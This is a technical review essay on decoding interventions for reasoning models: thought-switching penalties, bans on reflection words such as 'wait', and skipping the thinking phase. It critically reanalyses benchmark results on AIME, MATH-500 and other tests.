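Adding "Wait" pushes a model to reconsider what it has written. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues argued that reasoning models already reconsider too much, and that on hard problems they keep switching strategies before working any of them out. Their remedy, the thought-switching penalty (TIP), raised one model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.3% to 44.1%.

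### Wrong answers change strategy more often

To count changes of strategy, the researchers divided each response into separate lines of thought. They read outputs of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, and collected expressions that signal a change of direction. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, then searched each response for such expressions and classified each one as a real change of strategy or just a habit of style. The researchers counted only real changes as boundaries between thoughts.

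Wang and colleagues applied this to QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and an earlier preview of R1. Wrong responses were on average 225% longer than right ones, with 418% more frequent switches between thoughts. In two conventional models, which do not write long chains of thought, right and wrong responses did not differ significantly in length. Later studies of smaller models found similar patterns. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, counted words such as "wait" and "however" in 6,023 responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and found twice as many in the wrong ones. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that accuracy on AIME fell as the number of such words rose.

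Problem difficulty could explain all of this. The models also switched more on the harder levels of MATH-500, and hard problems produce more wrong answers whether or not switching does harm. Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty, and Wang and colleagues did this for length. They sampled four answers to each AIME 2024 problem and kept the shortest, a method called laconic decoding. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 71.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 73.9% to 81.4% for R1. So shorter attempts at the same problem are more often right, but, as with rejection sampling, an attempt may be long because it was already going badly.

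### Good ideas abandoned, or no good ideas

The extra switching could come from underthinking or from a lack of understanding. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues asked whether any of the abandoned thoughts could have led to the correct answer.

Two judge models, both trained on R1's outputs, received the problem, one thought from the response and the correct answer. They were told to follow the thought to its conclusion if it could lead to that answer, and to rate their confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2.

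The researchers used these verdicts to calculate an underthinking score. If a wrong response has T tokens and its first correct thought ends at token F, then

underthinking score = 1 − F/T

A response with no correct thought scores 0, because the researchers attribute it to a lack of understanding. The score for a test is the average over all wrong responses. In their example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 25 thoughts and 7,681 tokens on one problem. Its first thought, which ended at token 411, was that two equations resembled those of ellipses, a workable start. The model then dropped the idea, wrote about 7,270 more tokens and finished with a guess. This response scores 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946.

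Average scores ranged from 0.37 for R1 to 0.76 for the R1 preview, both on AIME 2024. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. That figure depends heavily on the judges, but if it is right, most of these failures began with a usable idea, which would be good evidence of quality defects.

The researchers checked the judges on the final thoughts of 90 responses, of which 35 were correct and 55 were wrong. The judges accepted 82.9% of the correct thoughts and rejected 81.8% of the wrong ones, which means they accepted ten wrong thoughts. That error rate may be tolerable for a single thought, but a long response gives the judges many chances to make a mistake. If a response contains ten thoughts, all of them wrong, and the judges' errors are independent, the chance that they accept at least one is 1 − 0.818^10, or about 87%. (This calculation and the next two are not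 in the paper.) Ten thoughts is not an extreme case, since QwQ-32B-Preview used about 16 switching words per response on AIME 2024. Judging errors alone could therefore push the figure above 70%, even if every thought were wrong.

The paper's other summary figures have the same weakness. In more than half of the wrong responses, the judges marked over 10% of the thoughts as correct, but judges with an 18% error rate would produce that result even if every thought were useless. They would also give a response of ten useless thoughts of equal length an average underthinking score of 0.52, well within the range the researchers reported.

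The true error rate on abandoned thoughts could be lower or higher than 18%. Errors are probably not independent, since the judges may err repeatedly on the same problem, which would concentrate the false positives in fewer responses. R1's score of 0.37 on AIME 2024 is also lower than the calculation would suggest. On the other hand, the check used final thoughts, which presumably often state an answer that the judges could compare with the correct one. An early thought that breaks off halfway is harder to assess, and a judge given the correct answer may be too quick to conclude that the thought could lead to it.

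A more direct test is to make the model continue from an abandoned thought without telling it the answer. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this to prepare training data in *SteadyThought*. They gave a model the question and one thought from its earlier response, almost entirely prevented it from generating words such as "wait" and "but", and kept the thought only if the model then reached the correct answer. But the model could have solved the question without the thought, so the test needs a comparison with continuations that start from the question alone.

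### The penalty and its settings

TIP changes the logits before the software samples the next token. If a token v has the logit z(v), the new logit is

z(v) − α, if v is a switching word and fewer than β tokens have passed since the current thought began

z(v), otherwise

The strength of the penalty is α and its duration is β. Wang and colleagues used α = 3 and β = 600. Suppose that, 200 tokens into a thought, "alternatively" has a probability of 30%. Subtracting 3 from its logit multiplies its weight by e^−3, or about 0.05, so the new probability is

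0.3 × 0.05 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

The penalty would reduce a word's probability from 88% to 27%, so a strong tendency to switch can still overcome it. The penalty ends after 600 tokens and resumes when a new thought begins.

The researchers chose these values using QwQ-32B-Preview on the 60 problems of AIME 2022 and 2023, reserving AIME 2024 for the final test. Across 20 combinations, accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 39.8% without a clear pattern. With α = 3, for instance, durations of 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens gave 35.2%, 39.3%, 38.5%, 39.8% and 37.1%. The grid has no entry without a penalty, so it cannot show whether any setting beat ordinary decoding on those problems.

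### Accuracy with the penalty

For the main results, Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from each of the three models at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model and test | pass@1 | pass@16 | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 62.7% → 74.0% | 16.1 → 13.9 (−14%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 81.7% → 83.0% | 8.2 → 4.5 (−45%) |
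| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 89.8% → 89.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 (−59%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 90.3% → 91.2% | 21.1 → 7.3 (−65%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500, hardest level | 83.1% → 83.7% | 95.8% → 96.4% | 12.6 → 5.7 (−55%) |

Each AIME score is based on 960 answers, so the difference between two QwQ scores has a standard error of at most 2.2 points from random sampling. QwQ's gain of 5.8 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least on these 30 problems. R1's gain of one point could easily be due to chance, and it is unclear whether the 2.7-point gain for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is.

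QwQ's gain from the penalty on AIME also grew with the number of attempts, from 5.8 points at pass@1 to 7.9 at pass@4, 9.8 at pass@8 and 11.3 at pass@16. The last figure amounts to between three and four extra problems. If the penalty had only made the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, the gain should have shrunk as k rose. R1's gain had vanished by pass@16.

The penalty also raised accuracy under majority voting. With a majority vote over four answers, QwQ scored 43.7% without TIP and 51.4% with it. Without TIP, even 16 votes reached only 44.6%, about the same as the average single answer with TIP. TIP helped less when laconic decoding selected the shortest of 16 answers, adding only 0.4 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.1 for R1.

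It is much less clear that reduced switching caused these gains. QwQ improved most on AIME, where its switching words fell least. On GPQA Diamond they fell by almost two thirds, but accuracy rose only 1.5 points. R1's switching words fell by more than half on AIME with hardly any benefit. Preventing a few premature switches that cause most of the lost accuracy might be enough to explain QwQ's gain on AIME, but the average distance between its switching words there rose only from 460 tokens to 516, a small increase for a gain of nearly six points.

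Wang and colleagues also report that underthinking decreased, based on a weighted version of their score that fell from 40.6% to 35.8% for QwQ on AIME. That version gives every correct answer a score of zero, so it falls whenever accuracy rises. Dividing each figure by the share of wrong answers gives 65.8% before the penalty and 64.0% after it, so by this measure the remaining wrong answers contained almost as much underthinking as before.

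R1 was also prompted to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Its accuracy on AIME went from 73.8% to 72.4%, and its switching words fell only from 13.8 to 12.0 per response. However, the prompt also included an instruction to keep responses brief, so this was not a clean test of whether a model can persist when asked.

### Should the penalty apply to every switch?

TIP penalizes early switches whether or not the current thought is any good. *SmartSwitch* criticizes this because a model on the wrong track needs to be able to leave it. Peng and colleagues measured how often models recover from a wrong first thought. They took responses whose first thought a judge model had marked wrong, kept that thought as the opening, and let the model continue. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B still reached the correct answer 13.2% of the time, and Qwen3-8B did so 23.5% of the time. Penalizing every early switch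 could prevent some of these recoveries.

The SmartSwitch method tries to intervene only when a switch looks like a mistake. When a word such as "alternatively" appears, a separate model called a process reward model scores the preceding thought. If the score is above 0.70, the software replaces the start of the new thought with a sentence telling the reasoning model that the earlier idea seemed promising and that it should continue with it. The software does this at most three times per problem.

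In a comparison on AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 28.9% with ordinary decoding, 29.0% with a prompt asking for thoroughness, 31.3% with TIP and 40.0% with SmartSwitch. The lead over TIP looks decisive until the threshold moves. At 0.69 or 0.71, SmartSwitch scored 30.0%, which is less than TIP. The four other models tested were just as sensitive:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.71 |
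|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

Changing the threshold by 0.01 should alter the decision for only a few thoughts, so the 7-billion-parameter model's 23-point drop is hard to explain. The paper describes its scores as averages over 32 answers, but every SmartSwitch score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which such averages would rarely produce. The scores appear to come from single runs, with the best threshold selected on the test itself.

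Some evidence supports intervening selectively. On AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 20.0% normally and 18.9% when the software intervened at every switch, up to the same limit of three. Selective intervention scored 36.7% with the reward model the researchers chose, but only 21.1% to 24.8% with three alternatives. These results do not establish that SmartSwitch is better than TIP.

Peng and colleagues retested TIP on four models, averaging eight runs on AIME 2024. They also included NoWait, which bans reflection words. The length changes in the table are averages over four tests.

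| Model | AIME 2024, ordinary decoding | With TIP | With NoWait | Length with TIP | Length with NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5% | 30.4% | 22.1% | −1.3% | −42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 58.3% | 55.8% | −1.2% | −22.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | 62.5% | 49.2% | −0.1% | −25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.5% | +0.8% | −17.7% |

TIP changed AIME scores by +2.9, −3.8, +2.1 and +0.4 points. With 240 answers per score, all four changes are small enough to be noise. The result for the smallest model is close to the 2.4 points in the SmartSwitch comparison, so TIP may help that model a little, but none of these gains is close to the original one for QwQ-32B-Preview. Both papers used TIP as a baseline for their own method, so neither group had much reason to find its best settings. Answer lengths barely changed, so any benefit from TIP probably does not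 come from extra computation.

Peng and colleagues found one large gain from TIP, which raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.8% to 81.1% on a set of 400 programming problems. But NoWait, SEAL (a method that steers the model's internal activations away from switching) and Peng and colleagues' own retraining method raised the same score by 8.5 to 11.6 points. Because four such different methods produced similar gains, an unusually low baseline is a more likely explanation than the merits of any one method. TIP slightly lowered the model's average score on the other three tests.

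### Banning reflection words to save tokens

TIP makes switching less likely for a while. Other researchers have banned the words that signal it outright, mainly to make responses shorter. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, looked for the most frequent words associated with reflection, and arrived at a list of 17. It includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also everyday words such as "but", "now" and "any". The software finds every token in the vocabulary that contains one of these words, and the researchers remove accidental matches by hand ("Ohio" contains "oh"). The software then gives the remaining tokens a large negative logit, so the model almost never produces them.

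The main results come from three models trained with reinforcement learning. AMC 2023 is an easier mathematics competition with 40 problems.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −16% to −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% to −29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −13% to −16% |

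The savings in length are consistent. The AIME changes are all within the noise of five runs, and the gain for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on AMC is the least likely to be due to chance. The limit of 32,768 tokens might still explain part of that gain, because the researchers marked a response wrong if it reached the limit before the reasoning was complete, and shorter responses reach it less often. NoWait lowered the accuracy of both models tried on all four image-based tests, by up to 7.3 points.

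The same researchers also tried NoWait on QwQ-32B-Preview, the model that gained most from TIP. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at 42.0%, while the average length fell from 8,979 tokens to 5,764. Preventing switches did not by itself improve the model's answers. But NoWait bans much more than switching, so it may have removed useful checks along with harmful changes of strategy. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes two uses of "wait", both of which a ban would remove. Before the model becomes confident in an answer, the word usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, and afterwards it usually introduces another check.

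NoWait substantially lowered the accuracy of distilled models, which are trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger model. Three smaller distilled Qwen3 models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that such models depend on the structure of the chains of thought they copied, so removing the words that connect the steps disrupts the reasoning. Peng and colleagues' results in the earlier table fit this explanation. NoWait lowered the three distilled models' AIME 2024 scores by 5.4 to 11.2 points and barely changed Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B is also the largest model in both comparisons, so size could be part of the reason. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) similarly objects to blanket bans on reflection words, and instead uses these words as cues to check whether the model has already thought enough.

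Ding and colleagues tested another ban, which they call a thinking-token penalty, on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It blocks eight words and phrases, including "wait", "but" and "okay", for the whole response. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, responses became about 30% shorter. Accuracy rose on two of the six mathematics tests and fell on four:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Words banned |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.2% | 77.7% |
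| OlympiadBench | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| Minerva | 29.3% | 27.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| AMC | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.4% | 18.8% |

The paper reports average accuracy of 43.9% without the ban and 44.0% with it, and concludes that the ban preserved accuracy. The unweighted averages of the six scores are 41.5% and 40.9%, a small loss. The token limit should also have favoured the ban, because ordinary responses on AIME 2024 averaged 7,410 tokens and many must have been cut off.

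Ding and colleagues offer a reason why reflection words accumulate. They inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none, and the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. That probability may still be small, but the increase suggests that some reflection words appear because of earlier ones and have little to do with the state of the solution.

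Banning any common words disturbs a model's writing, so a good experiment also bans some unrelated words as a control. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) did this in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, where they banned 35 words in two distilled models, with five runs per setting. There is no agreed list of reflection words, and theirs even includes "I" and "we". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) lists ten that DeepSeek counted when it studied R1, including "mistake" and "verify". The table shows pass@1 for the 7-billion-parameter model. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro are broad tests of reasoning and academic knowledge.

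| Words banned | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| Reflection words | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| Other words of similar frequency | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |
| Random words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |

Banning reflection words worked better than banning other words on every test, so the choice of words matters. But banning unrelated words of similar frequency also produced about half the gain on BIG-Bench Hard and a quarter of the gain on MMLU-Pro. The smaller model gained slightly on those two tests, but its accuracy on AIME fell from 15.1% to 10.1%.

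Banning reflection words raised the larger model's pass@16 on AIME from 48.1% to 58.8%, a gain comparable to TIP's for QwQ-32B-Preview. But Yu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which probably cut off many attempts before they reached an answer. In Peng and colleagues' tests, even R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model from the same family, averaged about 9,000 tokens on AIME. A ban that shortens responses lets more of them finish, which could raise pass@16 without improving the reasoning.

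The ban also left much of the checking in place. Yu and colleagues found that models still verified and revised their work without the usual words. Wang, Feng and colleagues describe an AMC problem on which Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times in its normal response. With the words banned, it still discarded a false solution, then checked the remaining one against both original equations.

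## Skipping the thinking phase

Unlike banning reflection words, NoThinking, which Ma and colleagues introduced in April 2025, removes the thinking phase. The software begins the model's turn with the start-of-thinking marker, the dummy sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and the end-of-thinking marker. The model then normally goes straight to its solution.

The request also differed between the two conditions. In the mathematics example, the normal prompt includes an instruction to think carefully and reason step by step, while the NoThinking prompt includes one to answer "directly without any thinking process". The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the dummy sentence from that of the instruction.

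A model that skips the thinking phase can still reason in its solution, which is itself a short chain of thought. One AIME 2024 problem gives log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10 and asks for xy. With thinking, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 6,099 tokens. It reached xy = 25 fairly early, doubted the result, spent much of the rest searching for x and y numerically, and came back to 25. With NoThinking, it wrote 373 tokens. It simplified both equations, used the fact that log_x(y) and log_y(x) are reciprocals, and arrived at 2xy = 50, so xy = 25.

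In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the final answer immediately and justify it afterwards. Qwen3.5-27B, with its thinking mode off, got 47.7% on GSM8K. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-14B, an older and smaller model, with NoThinking. It scored 94.8% and wrote 286 tokens per question. The models and prompts differ, but a gap of that size suggests that accuracy on grade-school problems depends mostly on writing out a short solution before answering.

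### Without a token limit

Ma and colleagues compared NoThinking with normal thinking in three ways, mostly on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In the first comparison, they set no limit on output length for either mode. They used four mathematics tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench), the programming test LiveCodeBench, and two sets of theorems, MiniF2F and ProofNet. The model had to prove the theorems in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every step.

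On MiniF2F and ProofNet, NoThinking had about the same pass@k as thinking at every k, using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five tests, it scored lower at pass@1 but caught up as k grew, using 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens.

Ma and colleagues do not explain the result on theorems. On ProofNet, a single attempt with full thinking succeeded only 5.5% of the time, so skipping the thinking could not lower accuracy much. MiniF2F is a better test because the corresponding figure was 34.8%. One of the paper's examples, from ProofNet, suggests a possible reason for the result. The theorem was that every element of a finite group has some power equal to the identity. The model spent its entire thinking phase going over the informal argument in English and wrote no Lean until the solution. If the difficulty lies in the Lean code, this kind of thinking can't help much, though one example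 is weak evidence.

Qwen-32B-Instruct, a conventional model of the same size, also closed the gap on AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench when k, the number of attempts, was large enough. A high pass@k on those two tests therefore does not distinguish a reasoning model from one without that training. The conventional model stayed well behind on both AIME sets and LiveCodeBench. The results on those tests suggest that the reasoning model can solve most of the same problems without a thinking phase on at least some attempts, and that thinking makes it solve them more reliably.

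### With equal token limits

For the second comparison, the researchers ran NoThinking, recorded its average length, and then capped normal thinking slightly below that average, forcing an answer at the cap. At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3%, compared with 28.9% for thinking. Below about 3,000 tokens, NoThinking generally led at every k in pass@k. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking led at pass@1, but NoThinking led from pass@2 onwards. On LiveCodeBench, however, thinking led at pass@1 even with small budgets, probably because NoThinking saved few tokens there.

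NoThinking's 51.3% against 28.9% with thinking is the paper's most striking result, but it shows only which use of 700 tokens is better, not that thinking did any harm. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 6,792 tokens on AMC 2023 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model from the same family. The 700-token cap therefore cut off most attempts in the middle of thinking, and the model had to answer without room for a worked solution. NoThinking used its 700 tokens to write a complete solution. When Yang and colleagues let the 7-billion-parameter model think at length, it scored 78.8% on the same test. Qwen3-8B scored low with thinking on GSM8K for the same reason, under a cap of 256 tokens.

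The matching was also slightly uneven, because the cap on thinking applied to every response, while NoThinking responses could be long on hard problems and short on easy ones as long as the average stayed the same.

To explain why NoThinking's lead grew with k, Ma and colleagues compared how varied each mode's answers were, measured by entropy, and found no consistent difference on average. NoThinking's answers were more varied on AIME 2025 at 3,500 tokens (3.43 against 3.03) but less varied on AMC 2023 at 700 tokens (1.45 against 1.98). Their variety did tend to be more uniform across questions, which the researchers suggest may help. The token cap could be a simpler explanation. If a problem takes this model 5,000 tokens of thinking, nearly every attempt that stops at 3,500 will fail, so even 64 attempts won't help much.

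### With many attempts in parallel

Because NoThinking does well at large k, Ma and colleagues tried generating many short attempts at once and selecting one. When a reliable checker is available, such as the Lean compiler for theorems, it can make the selection. With Lean, NoThinking reached 36.4% on MiniF2F and 6.9% on ProofNet, slightly above a single full-length attempt with thinking, and used about a quarter as many tokens in total. Latency, which they measured by the longest attempt, fell by a factor of 6.5 to 7.2.

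Most tasks have no such checker, so the researchers used the model's own confidence. For each attempt, the software measures how far the model's token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token would be equally likely. It ranks the N attempts from most to least confident and gives the attempt at rank r a weight of √(N − r + 1). It then adds up the weights of attempts with the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total. With four attempts, the weights are 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 1. If the two least confident attempts agree, their combined weight is 2.41, which is more than the most confident attempt has on its own.

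With this method, NoThinking scored 55.8% on OlympiadBench, compared with 54.1% for one unrestricted attempt with thinking, at a ninth of the latency. But the two sides differ in voting as well as in thinking. The paper's appendix also has scores for thinking with the same kind of voting and the same token limits:

| Test and token limit | Thinking, voting | NoThinking, voting | Thinking, pass@k | NoThinking, pass@k |
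|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 30.0% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 53.7% |
| AIME 2025, 4,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 77.5% | 85.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 | 58.5% | 55.8% | 69.4% | 71.2% |

On OlympiadBench, thinking with voting did better than NoThinking with voting, so the gain over the single attempt came from the voting. NoThinking leads by one problem on each AIME set at 3,500 tokens. It leads by three problems out of 40 on AMC 2023, but that lead disappears under a plain majority vote, where both modes score 77.5%.

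NoThinking has the higher pass@k in every row, by almost 14 points in one case. Its attempts included correct answers to more problems, but voting often failed to select them, so little of that advantage remained after selection.

### Tests by other researchers

Yang and colleagues used NoThinking as a baseline for their method, which stops the thinking phase early. They allowed up to 16,384 tokens, so normal thinking usually had room to finish. Each arrow goes from accuracy with normal thinking to accuracy with NoThinking, and length is given as a share of the normal length.

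| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.6% → 87.1% | 87.4% → 80.6% | 78.8% → 65.0% | 41.7% → 26.7% | 23.7% → 29.8% |
| Length | 19% | 22% | 28% | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.1% → 94.8% | 93.8% → 85.0% | 95.0% → 77.5% | 70.0% → 26.7% | 60.1% → 50.5% |
| Length | 14% | 27% | 30% | 68% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.7% → 96.2% | 93.8% → 94.8% | 92.5% → 87.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 63.1% → 63.6% |
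| Length | 78% | 87% | 102% | 100% | 105% |

Without its thinking phase, Qwen3-14B lost 43 points on AIME 2024 but almost nothing on GSM8K. The AIME drop is far larger than noise could explain, even with only 30 problems. The thinking phase is clearly worth having on hard problems when the model has enough tokens to finish.

QwQ-32B's AIME score stayed exactly the same, but so did the length of its responses. Yang and colleagues report that the end-of-thinking marker doesn't reliably work on this model, which goes on reasoning after the marker and often writes it again. The intervention did not take effect on the three harder tests, so the unchanged AIME accuracy doesn't show that QwQ-32B can do without thinking.

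(The QwQ-32B figures also need some caution. Its normal accuracy and length on MATH-500 are identical to Qwen3-14B's, down to the last of 4,508 tokens, and two of its other lengths also match those of other models. Some of these may be copying errors.)

The one clear gain in the table, from 23.7% to 29.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA Diamond, comes from a faulty baseline. The score with thinking was below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so many probably hit the limit before giving an answer. Skipping the thinking phase allowed the model to reach an answer, but its score was still not far above guessing.

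### Reasoning that resumes after the marker

Models on which the marker mostly works also sometimes keep reasoning, though QwQ-32B is an extreme case. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Zhu and Li (2025), cites two studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning when told to skip it, while models trained on examples of reasoning complied. QwQ-32B belongs to the first group and the R1-Distill models to the second.

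The dummy sentence does not always stop the reasoning, though. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) generated 256 responses to each problem on four mathematics tests, with and without the dummy sentence, and looked for responses that resumed the long reasoning after the marker. This happened without any instruction in the prompt in 42.6% of responses on AIME 2024, 22.2% on AMC 2023, 19.7% on OlympiadBench and 9.4% on MATH-500. The rate was broadly higher on harder tests.

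Average pass@256 was 86.4% with normal thinking and 85.0% with the dummy sentence. Ma and colleagues had found a similarly close match at large k. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues then removed the responses that had resumed reasoning, and the average fell to 75.0%. The AIME 2024 score fell from 73.3% to 46.7%, or from 22 problems to 14, because every correct answer to the other eight had come from a response that resumed reasoning.

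Removing responses also lowers pass@k by leaving fewer attempts, but this effect should be small. Removing 42.6% of responses at random would eliminate all the correct answers to a problem with three of them only about 8% of the time. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to losing the resumed reasoning. That weakens the case that models can do without thinking if they get enough attempts, because some successful attempts contained long reasoning elsewhere in the response.

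Reasoning after the marker doesn't fully make up for the missing phase. In Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' test with the dummy sentence, pass@256 on AIME 2024 was only 3.4 points below normal, but pass@1 was 16.9 points below because the model resumed its reasoning too rarely to be reliable. In Yang and colleagues' table, Qwen3-14B wrote 7,337 tokens per AIME problem after the marker, over two thirds of its normal length, and still solved only 26.7%. Either reasoning works less well outside its usual place or many of these responses were unproductive loops, and the averages don't distinguish between them.

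Training can move the reasoning nearly completely past the marker. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues retrained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the dummy sentence always present, rewarding correct answers and penalizing length only once the model was accurate enough. The retrained model resumed reasoning in 81.5% of its AIME 2024 responses but only 0.3% of its GSM8K responses. On AIME it scored 58.1% with 11,281 tokens, similar to the 56.0% with 12,328 tokens that the same model reached after ordinary reinforcement learning with its thinking phase intact. This isn't an inference-time intervention because it changed the weights, but it shows that long reasoning can work on either side of the marker.

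Measuring only the length of the thinking phase would count all of this reasoning as saved, so the total length of the response is the safer measure.

### Questions easy enough to skip thinking

Skipping the thinking phase lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.3 points, which suggests that thinking adds little on easy questions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *AdaptThink* before they trained a model to choose between thinking and answering immediately. They used an empty thinking block instead of the dummy sentence and allowed about 16,000 tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered each MATH-500 problem 16 times in each mode, and they grouped the results by the test's five difficulty levels.

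Accuracy was about the same with and without thinking at Levels 1 to 3, though slightly higher without it at Level 1. At each level from 1 to 4, thinking raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems. Its clear benefits were on the harder problems.

The averages for whole tests show what skipping cost the untrained models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU |
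|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.0% → 69.8% | 80.6% → 67.2% | 29.4% → 14.0% | 35.7% → 20.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.9% → 85.1% | 90.2% → 80.6% | 53.5% → 24.2% | 63.4% → 51.2% |

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Skipping the thinking phase on GSM8K cost the 1.5-billion-parameter model 9.2 points and the 7-billion-parameter model 2.8. The kind of question matters too. MMLU does not look harder than competition mathematics, but the larger model lost 12 points there. Its responses without thinking averaged 128 tokens, so it may have written too little of a solution for the reasoning to happen there instead. (The smaller model's 20.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that some of its answers were missing or unreadable.)

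On the easiest questions, the solution seems to repeat work already done in the thinking phase, since the model writes much the same solution without it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took the questions on which their trained 7-billion-parameter model chose to skip thinking, and examined the model's responses to them from before that training. Its solutions averaged 321 tokens after normal thinking and 341 after an empty thinking block. Words such as "Wait" appeared in 0.7% and 0.9% of them, respectively. So the model did not compensate by visibly rechecking its work in the solution, although a word search misses any checking that uses other words.

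This is mostly verbose overthinking. The small advantage of skipping thinking at Level 1 is the only sign here that thinking made answers worse, and it is weak evidence.

The trained models give some further support. The training method can add a bonus for skipping thinking, but the researchers also trained the smaller model without the bonus, so that only accuracy counted. It still skipped thinking on 70.4% of GSM8K questions and 50.0% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 0.2% on AIME 2024. Half of the training samples were responses that skipped thinking, so a share near 50% could just mean that the model had learned no preference. It is harder to explain that way why the model almost never skipped thinking on AIME.

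### Models with a built-in switch

Many newer models have a built-in non-thinking mode. Zhu and Li list Qwen3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others. Their developers trained them to answer with or without thinking, so turning thinking off is a different test from skipping it with a prefill, which is text that the software writes at the start of the model's turn.

A model trained only to think first has hardly ever seen an empty thinking phase. Zhang, Lin and colleagues put the chance that the R1-Distill models end their thinking phase immediately at about zero. If accuracy drops when an empty thinking phase is prefilled, part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, and the model may be able to answer better without thinking than the test shows. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is fairly strong evidence that the question didn't need the thinking phase, since the model had no practice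 at skipping it.

If a model has a built-in switch for turning off thinking, unfamiliarity with answering that way can't explain a low score. But a high score partly reflects what the developers trained the model to do in its non-thinking mode, including how much of a solution to write, so it is weaker evidence of whether the thinking mode wastes an ability it already had.

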